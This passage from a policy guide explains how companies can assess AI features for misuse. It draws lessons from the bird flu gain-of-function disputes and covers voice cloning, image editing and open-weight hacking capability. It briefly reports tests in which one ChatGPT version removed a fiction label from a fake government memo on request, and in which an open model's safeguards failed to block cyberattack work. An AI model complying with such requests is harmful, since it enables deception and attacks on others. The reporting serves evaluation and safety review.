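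Which version a company tested also matters. In the Brennan Center's first round, one version of ChatGPT offered to make a fake government memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and would not remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. Ahmed reports that OpenAI has since closed this gap. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives separate results for the two models, as every card should when users can choose between versions.

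### What "Unmitigated?" measured

These examples cover a few products from three companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, examined what 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. The sample consisted of the 100 largest by stock market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They searched these for keywords about AI and its risks, then used a language model to match the resulting passages to a list of 24 risks. People checked every classification. The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. In June 2026 they also emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact details,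 inviting them to correct errors or send missing documents, and 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the 1,000 largest, the researchers estimated 62 percent, with a margin of error from 54 to 70 percent. The risks closest to misuse of a new feature did as follows:

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
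| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |

The study measured what companies publish about misuse, so the 62 percent is not the share that don't assess it. That figure would include a company with a large safety team if its legal department kept the team's work out of public documents. It would leave out a company that had never tested anything but whose annual report had one sentence about criminals using AI.

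Most of the companies do not launch AI features like those above either. Nestlé and Saudi Aramco, for example, mainly use AI in their own business. Only 13 of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, develop general-purpose AI models. Those 13 acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because the researchers ranked companies by stock market value and neither was publicly listed.

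The categories are also too broad to answer questions about particular features. "Fraud and scams" includes humiliating and sexual images, so a bank that mentions fake emails and an app maker that mentions fake nudes would count as acknowledging the same risk.

The study is more useful for showing what companies leave out of what they publish. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described a measure without naming any of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues had planned to link each measure to the risk it addressed, but companies seldom gave enough detail. An outsider who reads that a company has "robust safeguards" for a product has the same difficulty telling which risks they address.

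The researchers also found no relation between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it. Weapons and cyberattacks were exceptions that ranked high on both. Companies may find it easier to write about criminals attacking them than about harm their own products could do to others. The researchers similarly suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public.

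### What silence proves

A promotional video is supposed to show good uses, so leaving out misuse does not mean that the company failed to test for it. The announcement for Images 2.5, for example, linked to the test results. Before treating a company's silence in a launch video as evidence that it did no testing, a critic should look for a system card, a policy page and any later safety update.

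A company that publishes nothing about misuse may still have reviewed it. It may fear that a list of misuses would give people ideas, or that a plaintiff's lawyer would use the list in court. The first worry is reasonable for methods but much weaker for results. For example, reporting that filters missed 2 percent of requests for fake nudes does not help anyone make one. The NSABB made a similar distinction in 2011, when it first advised that the two bird flu papers be published without the details needed to repeat the experiments, though it later supported publishing revised versions in full. The legal worry is probably stronger, but withholding the information for that reason protects the company rather than the people shown in the fake images.

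When a company publishes nothing about misuse testing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested carefully or not at all, and they don't have to assume that it did. Only the company could settle the question. A journalist or business customer can fairly write "the company has not shown that it assessed this misuse", but would need evidence from inside the company to write "the company did not assess it".

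Publishing more does not always help. Listing dangers is easy, and the Sora 2 card lists impersonation and fraud without giving any results to show how well the safeguards worked. Standard reporting forms have the same weakness. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary international scheme, came out in May 2026 with more precise questions than the first version. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

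### Telling an assessment from a showcase

The best evidence that a company reviewed a feature for misuse is material it would have found hard to write without doing the review. The signs below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

1. The company names a misuser and an aim. "A former partner could make sexual audio in someone's voice" shows more thought than "harmful content", but it takes only a minute to write.
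2. Every new function in the announcement also appears in the safety document, with a reason why it does or does not add risk. A reader can check this by searching for the names of the functions. Shared prompts in Images 2.5 would fail, because OpenAI lists them and gives no view of their risk.
3. The misuse that the company considers most serious has its own test result. Neither of OpenAI's cards fully meets this standard. The Sora 2 card comes closer, with its separate figure for sexual material that uses a person's likeness.
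4. The results include the number of attempts, some examples of what counted as a failure, and the same test on the previous version. In the Images 2.5 card OpenAI provides the comparison, but gives percentages without the number of prompts behind them.
5. The company dates each change to its safeguards and reports the ones that make a product more permissive. An entry such as "We removed the visible watermark in June, for these reasons" would be a good sign, even for a reader who disliked the decision.
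6. It describes a test that went badly, what it changed as a result, and how the product did when it repeated the test. A company that only wanted to show off would have little reason to mention the first attempt.
7. It set a limit before testing and publishes it with the result. For an image editor the limit might be that no more than one in 500 attempts to undress a real person may succeed, including attempts by testers who keep trying. If the first result was one in 60 and the launch moved back a month, the company has shown that its review could stop something.

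## Weighing benefits against possible harm

A company may know from testing that its image editor will alter a photo to make a stranger appear nude in one of every 500 attempts, but it still has to judge whether the editor does enough good to justify launching it. Biologists have tried to answer this kind of question with arithmetic. In their best-known attempt, the two sides' answers differed by a factor of about 40 million.

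### Two estimates of the same risk

In 2014 and 2015, Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, debated Ron Fouchier in the journal mBio about the airborne bird flu viruses, which researchers had tested on ferrets as a model for people. Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had made one of these viruses. The two sides disagreed about the chance that a laboratory worker would catch such a virus by accident and start a pandemic. Neither side quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, although Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to estimate it.

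Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths such research could cause, starting with accident records. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected. They calculated that each laboratory-year would cause, on average, between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

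They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons its result might be too high or too low. For example, most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that historical averages did not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. He started from a lower infection rate and reduced his risk estimate further at each step. The last column shows how much each step lowers his estimate compared with the one he was answering.

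| Step | Fouchier's reasoning | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | None of the reported infections involved a virus, in 70,000 worker-years, and only ten people can enter his laboratory | 14 |
| Containment and training | Staff handle the virus in airtight cabinets and work with animals in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | It prevents about 65 percent of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs | Given at once, they prevent about 80 percent of infections | 5 |
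| Less virus to pass on | A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less of it | 100 |
| Quarantine | The worker meets one person or nobody, instead of about 100 people | 100 |
| Poor fit to humans | The virus has adapted to ferrets | 2 |

Ron Fouchier concluded that a laboratory infection would spread to another person far less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate was about one pandemic per thousand years of laboratory work.

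Three round numbers account for most of the gap: 10 for containment, 100 for quarantine and 100 for the reduction in virus shed. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual containment measures worked. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the 10 arbitrary, found no data behind the 100 for quarantine, and thought a factor of 5 to 8 more likely for shedding. With their shedding figure, and without the factors for containment and quarantine, Fouchier's method gives about one escape in two million years. That is still a small risk, but more than ten thousand times his published estimate.

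They also accused him of counting some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the accident records had already had vaccines or prompt treatment. They objected, too, to his use of a record with no viral infections. Under a common statistical rule, an event that nobody has seen in a given number of years could still have a true yearly rate as high as three divided by that number.

The most useful criticism for reviewers in other fields concerns the multiplication itself. It treats the precautions as if they failed independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infected worker in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the spread by a factor of ten at most, however strict it is. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at CDC in which staff had sent material out of a secure laboratory without realising that it was dangerous.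 Precautions in the first laboratory could not protect people in the next one. (Fouchier later noted that none of these incidents had caused an infection.)

Fouchier's claim that the viruses would spread poorly in people also weakened his case for making them, because the research was supposed to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains made this way would be dangerous to people. That would cut the risk to a quarter, but it would also make three out of four warnings based on the research false. Similarly, a team that considers its voice cloner too robotic to fool a relative should also lower its estimate of how much the tool would help someone who has lost their speech.

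### What the funding pause produced

In October 2014, before the dispute began, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It did so after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in its own laboratories, and wanted time to find a better way to weigh the benefits of such research against its possible harm. The pause initially affected 18 NIH projects, and officials soon exempted a few of them.

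NIH then paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the December 2015 draft ran to 1,001 pages and covered accidents, deliberate harm and benefits. According to NSABB (2016), the board advised on the study's design and NIH oversaw the contractor. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for people without a personal stake to direct the assessment. This arrangement did not quite meet that request, because NIH funded the research being assessed.

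Officials had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked on the study, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they could only estimate how much riskier one experiment was than another. They found that human error mattered most. In one scenario, they estimated that a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. But the only measurements of human error they found from biological laboratories were for animal bites, so they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

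Relative risk is easy to estimate but hard to base a decision on. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, gives the example of a modified seasonal flu virus that is two to three times more likely to escape local control and could kill ten times as many people worldwide, which makes the risk 20 to 30 times higher. That is enough to justify stricter precautions, but it cannot show whether the experiment is worth doing, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. Casagrande suspected that much of the public argument arose because this benchmark was missing. The choice of comparison also mattered. The draft's summaries used the 1918 virus, but when the analysts accounted for people's existing immunity, the 1957 pandemic virus became the most dangerous natural strain. Compared with that strain, some changes that had looked alarming added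 little risk.

The study did find critical benefits in several kinds of influenza and coronavirus research. It also recommended giving deliberate harm as much attention as accidents. If thieves used a stolen virus to infect a member of the public even once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal the risk from accidents.

The funding pause ended with a review procedure rather than a numerical measure of benefit against harm. The NSABB advised the government to resume funding once it had a system for reviewing each project. That system was P3CO, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that funding resumed in December 2017.

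Nearly a decade later, experts still disagree about what the research has achieved. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO reviewed 18 publications and reports, along with an executive order, and interviewed eight experts. Seven said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them considered the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them partly for their range of views, so the split doesn't measure opinion across the field. The literature was similarly divided, partly over what counts as a benefit. Some sources counted any knowledge that later proved useful, while others counted only research that led directly to a vaccine or treatment.

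Seven of the eight experts and most of the literature accepted that the research was risky, so there was much more agreement about the risks than the benefits. Yet none of the publications identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. One expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations. Reviewers in this field therefore have to weigh disputed benefits against possible harm without knowing whether the research has ever caused any.

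### A formula for added harm

Misuse of an ordinary AI feature is easier to estimate because it happens more often. For each likely misuse, a reviewer can calculate:

**Added harm = uses × misuse share × success rate × harm per case × share that would not have happened anyway × share that safeguards fail to stop**

- **Uses** are how many times people use the feature in a year. For a voice cloner, one use could mean one copied voice.
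- **Misuse share** is the proportion of those uses that are attempts at the misuse in question.
- **Success rate** is the proportion of attempts that would achieve their aim if no safeguard stopped them.
- **Harm per case** is the average loss when an attempt succeeds, in money or another unit.
- **The share that would not have happened anyway** leaves out cases in which the misuser would have done the same damage with another tool.
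- **The share that safeguards fail to stop** covers everything the company does to prevent the misuse, taken together.

The last definition includes the word "together" because of Fouchier's difficulty with quarantine. A filter, a fraud detector and a rule for suspending accounts may each stop half of all attempts when tested alone. If they failed independently, the three combined would stop seven attempts in eight, but they will stop far fewer if they all miss the same innocent-looking requests. The company should therefore test them as a set.

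The success rate must exclude the effect of safeguards, or the calculation will count them twice. The formula works best for one misuse at a time. For the hypothetical voice cloner, a reviewer would calculate the money that fraudsters take from relatives separately from the number of people humiliated by former partners, because there is no sensible way to convert one into the other. Leaving the harm per case out of the formula gives the number of extra victims, which is often more informative than a sum of money.

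### The voice cloner in numbers

Here is the calculation for one entry in the voice cloner's misuse table, the fraudster who imitates a relative to get money. The values only illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates for any real product.

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices copied in a year | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Misuse share | 0.02% | 1% | 50 |
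| Success rate | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Harm per case | $2,000 | $10,000 | 5 |
| Would not have happened anyway | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Safeguards fail to stop | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| **Extra victims in a year** | **2** | **3,000** | **1,500** |
| **Added harm in a year** | **$4,000** | **$30 million** | **7,500** |

None of the values looks absurd, yet the high result is 7,500 times the low one. A committee could not responsibly approve or reject the launch on this basis, but it can see that it needs to investigate the misuse share next, because that contributes far more to the uncertainty than anything else. The product team may prefer to argue about whether fraudsters would use a rival's cloner instead, but settling that question would narrow the range by a factor of only three.

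A limited release could narrow the range of estimates for the share of copied voices that are misused. The app receives every text it reads aloud, so trained staff could check how people use a random sample of 3,000 copied voices, after telling users that staff may check. Staff should read each text before the app releases the recording. Otherwise, if the high estimates are right, the trial itself would create four or five extra victims.

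If staff found no attempted fraud in the sample, they could apply the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used and put the misuse share at no more than 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. The high estimate would fall from $30 million to $3 million, and from 3,000 extra victims to 300. Finding 30 attempts would suggest that the high estimate was about right. Either result would be worth a delay of a few weeks.

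Finding no fraud in the sample would not rule out misuse, because fraudsters may not have discovered the feature yet, may avoid an app whose staff read the texts, or may write messages that look harmless. The company should repeat the count after the full launch, when more people know about the feature.

Improving a safeguard can matter more than refining the estimate. The low and high values for safeguards are close together only because a tick box stops hardly anyone. If the company replaced the tick box with a check that stopped 95 percent of attempts, the original high estimate would drop to $1.5 million and 150 extra victims, even if the team learned nothing more about fraudsters.

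The formula is much less useful for a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon. Almost nobody will try, the harm could be enormous, and a sample of 3,000 conversations would probably contain no attempts whether the danger was real or not. Reviewers would face the same problem as Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier. For such launches, setting a limit on the model's capabilities in advance is safer than relying on an average.

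### Who benefits and who is harmed

A software company has better evidence for these calculations than a biosecurity committee does. It can count uses, try a feature on a small group and, a few months later, compare its forecast with what happened. A committee cannot check Fouchier's estimate this way, because the Fouchier figure is 33 billion years.

Companies could further improve the evidence by sharing it. Ritterson and Casagrande describe a 1974 plane crash near Washington that killed 92 people, weeks after a second airline nearly had the same accident. The second airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The government then set up a system for reporting mistakes and near misses without blame. A similar record of attempted voice fraud would give a company launching its first voice cloner a reasonable starting value for the misuse share.

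The benefits are harder to estimate fairly, because the company that sells the feature usually estimates them. Fouchier also had a stake, and his article disclosed his research funding and a related patent. A product team has a more direct interest, and its usual measures, revenue and usage, overstate the benefits because they include the fraudster's subscription and every recording the fraudster makes.

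Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the benefits of risky research should be compared with what the same money and time could achieve in other work against influenza, rather than with doing nothing. For the voice cloner, the alternative might be a version that copies a voice only after the speaker has read a sentence aloud. Authors narrating their own books could still use it, and so could people who are losing their speech but can still talk. The extra benefit of a version without this check would go mainly to people who have already lost their speech and have only old recordings, and to those who want to copy somebody else. The first group has a strong claim, but the company could help them individually without opening the feature to everyone.

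Even an accurate estimate of benefits does not settle whether to release a feature if the benefits go to some people and the harm to others. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis written for NIH during the funding pause, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid argues that risky research is harder to justify when the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or when nobody compensates those it harms. Both conditions apply to a grandmother who loses her savings to a scammer using a copied voice and has never heard of the app that copied it. A company shouldn't simply subtract her loss from its customers' enjoyment.

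Selgelid uses eight considerations to place a project on a scale from most to least acceptable, with no sharp cutoff. That fairly describes how ethical judgements work, but a launch committee has to say yes or no. The limit the committee sets before testing could be a maximum number of extra victims for each kind of harm.

### Whether the numbers can be bent

A sceptic could object that such calculations can justify any conclusion. The voice cloner's team could report the low column's $4,000 of harm a year, while its critics could report the high column's $30 million.

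The mBio dispute supports the sceptic. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, Klotz (2015) took the very low infection rate that Fouchier had used to argue that the risk was negligible and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. Assuming a 10 percent chance that an infection would spread worldwide, Klotz calculated a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic. Klotz thought such a pandemic could kill 140 million people, which gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths.

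But people could check each of these numbers because the authors had written them down. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that only a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30. He also accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's criticisms: that the factor of 10 for containment needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He could have avoided these concessions more easily if he had written only that his laboratory was "extremely safe".

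Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures could also be checked. They put the lowest death toll from a pandemic at 2 million, but 24 percent of 7 billion people, with 1 percent of them dying, comes to about 17 million. Readers can find this mistake with simple arithmetic, which they could not do if the risk were described only as "a devastating pandemic".

The two sides still disagreed after the checking. Fouchier conceded the three points but still thought the research should not face special restrictions. Writing down assumptions shows where people disagree, though it cannot make them agree about how much risk to accept. It also makes a biased estimate harder to defend, as long as someone outside the team can see the assumptions. GAO found that HHS does not always publish key information about its risk reviews, which makes them hard for outsiders to challenge.

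A few rules can make a company's estimates harder to manipulate. The product team may propose values, but someone without a stake in the launch should choose them. Each value needs a source or the label "guess." The committee should see the whole range, because a single figure in the middle hides how little anyone knows. Three months after launch, someone should compare the forecast with the actual figures, allowing for victims who never complained. If a team forecast two victims and the company has already confirmed forty, the committee should review the launch again and give that team's next low estimate much less weight.

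## Choosing safeguards and how widely to release

After weighing benefits against harm, a launch committee can usually do more than approve or reject a feature. It can ask for a delay, limit access to some customers, remove the most dangerous function or add filters. Each of these options needs preparation, so a committee that meets the day before a launch may find that none is ready. The NSABB faced a similar problem in 2012, when it had to advise on two finished papers about bird flu.

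### Two papers ready for publication

The work began in 2006, when NIH asked a panel of experts to set priorities for research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. The panel wanted to know how the virus might come to spread from person to person, and NIH funded several projects to find out. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the panel considered laboratory safety closely but that, according to one member, the danger of misuse "didn't really surface".

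By 2011 two of the funded teams had each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, announced his result at a conference in Malta in September and sent a paper to the journal Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent one to Nature. The journals' editors saw that someone could use the results to make a weapon and asked the NSABB whether to publish.

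Eight board members received the papers on October 12, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the discussion, which took five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. In six years the board had never before recommended withholding anything. It had no legal power over the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but HHS announced in late December that it would follow the advice.

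The advice depended on a way to get the details to the people who needed them, and there was none. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. In *One Study, Two Paths*, the board member Ken Berns gives a blunter reason: "no agency was willing to take it on". To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, sharing the details only with approved people looked like withholding them, and the dispute could have damaged a new international agreement on sharing flu samples.

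In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by flu researchers, called for full publication. The authors explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had not realised. NIH then asked the board to reconsider. The board met on March 29 and 30 and could in practice recommend only full publication or none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

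NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority thought people could misuse Fouchier's paper directly. They also doubted that its benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The US government accepted the board's advice in April, according to a statement by Collins (2012). Nature published its paper on May 2, and Science followed in June.

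The reversal does not show that the first advice was wrong. New information had made the papers look less dangerous, but several members, including acting chair Paul Keim, said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The board unanimously called for a way to provide such access in future.

### What an earlier review could have changed

By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and an audience in Malta had heard one of the main results, so the board could only decide who could read the rest. A reviewer in 2006 could have asked for a different experiment, and Kawaoka's paper suggests how much that might have helped. His virus was milder than Fouchier's, and even the six members who opposed Fouchier's paper voted to publish Kawaoka's.

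The NSABB also concluded that someone should identify such concerns early in the research, not "when a manuscript is ready for publication". It had recommended early reporting in 2007, but scientists resisted new procedures and the government largely let the matter drop. The first federal DURC policy came out on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting.

In a software company, the equivalent of a finished manuscript is a finished feature with a launch date and an advertising budget. If reviewers first see a voice cloner at that stage, they can't offer it to speech clinics first unless someone has already built an application form, a vetting process and a separate way to get access. Removing a sharing button at the design stage takes an afternoon. Reviewers should therefore assess a feature when a team proposes it, then test what the team built before launch.

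### Eight choices

| Choice | Misuse it reduces | Cost to legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | All misuse of this feature | They get nothing | A rival launches the same thing |
| Delay | Misuse in the meantime, and later misuse if the company or others use the time to prepare | They wait | The new date arrives and nothing has changed |
| Limit to vetted users | Casual misuse, and crime by strangers | Shuts out people with no institution behind them | Careless vetting, or a customer who shares access |
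| Remove a capability | Whatever depended on it | They lose the same ability | What remains is still enough, or users put it back |
| Refuse certain requests | Misuse that shows in the request | Blocks some harmless requests | The request looks innocent, or the person keeps trying |
| Mark outputs | Deception, if the audience checks | A visible label spoils some work | Nobody checks, or the mark gets lost |
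| Cap use | Misuse that needs volume, such as spam | Heavy users run out | One picture can be enough to hurt someone |
| Release fully | None | None | The review missed something |

A company can combine most of these, as OpenAI did with invitations, upload bans, filters and watermarks when it launched Sora 2. It should choose the combination based on its list of misuses, because a safeguard that works well against one may do nothing against another. A cap of twenty pictures a day would hinder a spammer but not someone who wants a single fake nude of a former partner. Companies can also add safeguards after a launch, as X did with Grok's image editing, but by then some people have already been harmed.

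### Access in stages

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's free chatbots. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had released a model of about the same size. Staging the release gave OpenAI nine months to watch for misuse, but it could not have reversed any stage, because each one let people download a model to their own computers.

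OpenAI has released its voice cloner, Voice Engine, much more slowly and kept it on its own servers. The company developed the model in late 2022 and used it in 2023 in ChatGPT and a service for developers, but only with professional actors' voices. It then let a few partners copy other voices. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to give up to 100 developers access, but stopped at about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators, artists and others.

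OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says that partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It also said that any broad release of such technology, by OpenAI or anyone else, should require a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

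The delay also gave others time to prepare. OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, which would help even if a fraudster used another company's voice-cloning tool.

The feature has since become a product called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that OpenAI widened access in December 2025 but still limited it to "eligible customers". The same limit applied in October 2026. OpenAI's developer instructions at that time also required a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, in a voice that matched the sample to be copied. Each organisation could create at most 20 custom voices.

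So the first condition of 2024 now has a working counterpart. The instructions do not include a no-go list, and they refer interested customers to the sales team but do not define who is eligible. That is a weak point in any vetted release, because salespeople have a financial incentive to approve customers. Someone else should set the criteria and check a sample of the customers the sales team admits.

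The consent sentence is a much better safeguard than a tick box, but it excludes some people who have lost their speech. During the preview, doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. A company that adopts this check needs an exception for patients like her, with a clinician to confirm what the patient wants.

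Other companies' choices limit how much misuse OpenAI can prevent by restricting voice cloning. xAI lets customers create up to 30 custom voices free in its online console, from clips of up to two minutes. A fraudster whom OpenAI turns away can try elsewhere, so the restrictions mainly stop people who would not have looked for a voice cloner.

In September 2026, OpenAI also said that its Astra model would soon be broadly available, but that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary users lose little when only these abilities are restricted, provided that the company can keep the two levels of access separate.

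### Removing a capability

The simplest way to stop people misusing a function is to leave it out. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to speak, it restricted the public version to preset voices from professional actors, as OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains. Customers who want a distinctive voice can now also create one without copying anybody, by describing it in words such as "calm" or "slightly hoarse". OpenAI offers this to every developer without requiring a consent recording. It is probably enough for many businesses that would otherwise ask for a voice cloner.

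An ability that a model has learned along with many others is harder to remove. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at attacking software as its training expanded. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

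Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

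Whether that was enough depends on which models K3.1 Pro is compared with. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights, the files that let people run a model themselves, "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account it met that aim, because the best closed models were still ahead. But closed models are a poor baseline for a model that anybody can download, because their owners can refuse requests and suspend accounts. A fairer comparison is V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Attackers could already get a slightly stronger hacking tool, so K3.1 Pro's release is easier to defend than it would seem from the jump from 33 to 81 percent alone.

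Removing the data was still worth trying, because other safeguards work badly on open models. The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks at all when British and American government institutes tested the model. People who download a model can also modify it. Restoring a missing skill takes more effort than removing a refusal, although a determined group with the right data could retrain the model.

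Reducing a model's hacking ability also hurts defenders, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hosted service could have given vetted defenders the full version, but Moonshot could not do this with the open release because it could not control who received the files.

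Moonshot published the figures with and without the safeguard, so readers can see how much the safeguard achieved. Few companies do this. The developer of an image editor could likewise report how many attempts to make a fake nude succeed with the filter on and off.

### Withholding a discovery

Sometimes the danger comes from a finding rather than a product. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

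This is close to what the NSABB first wanted for the bird flu papers, and it has a better chance of working. Health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in order to spot dangerous strains in nature, so withholding the details also withheld much of the benefit. Website owners need to know only that they should move to post-quantum standards, not how an attack on their encryption works. These newer methods are built on different mathematics, and the companies say they do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

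Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outside cryptographers cannot check the findings or judge how urgent the move is, and vague warnings can cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the statement came out. Secrecy will also not last. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third can, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones. Withholding the methods gives people time to make the repair, and is useful only if they make it.

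Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently, publishing details in July of attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither finding affected any system in use. A company that finds a way around its own image filter can apply the same distinction by keeping the method private until it has fixed the filter, then publishing an account.

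### What a company can take back

Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who voted on the bird flu papers, kept reminding colleagues that "you can't unring a bell". How much of an AI release a company can undo depends on what it has released.

| Released | Can the company stop further use? | Can it undo what has happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature on its own servers | Yes, often within hours | No |
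| A copied voice stored on its servers | Yes, by deleting the voice | No, the recordings remain |
| A picture that a user has shared | Only on services that agree to remove it | No |
| Downloaded weights | No | No |
| A published method | No | No |

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update, and withdrawing it could not undo the conversations people had already had. For most features, the delay before anyone notices a problem matters more than the time it takes to switch the feature off.

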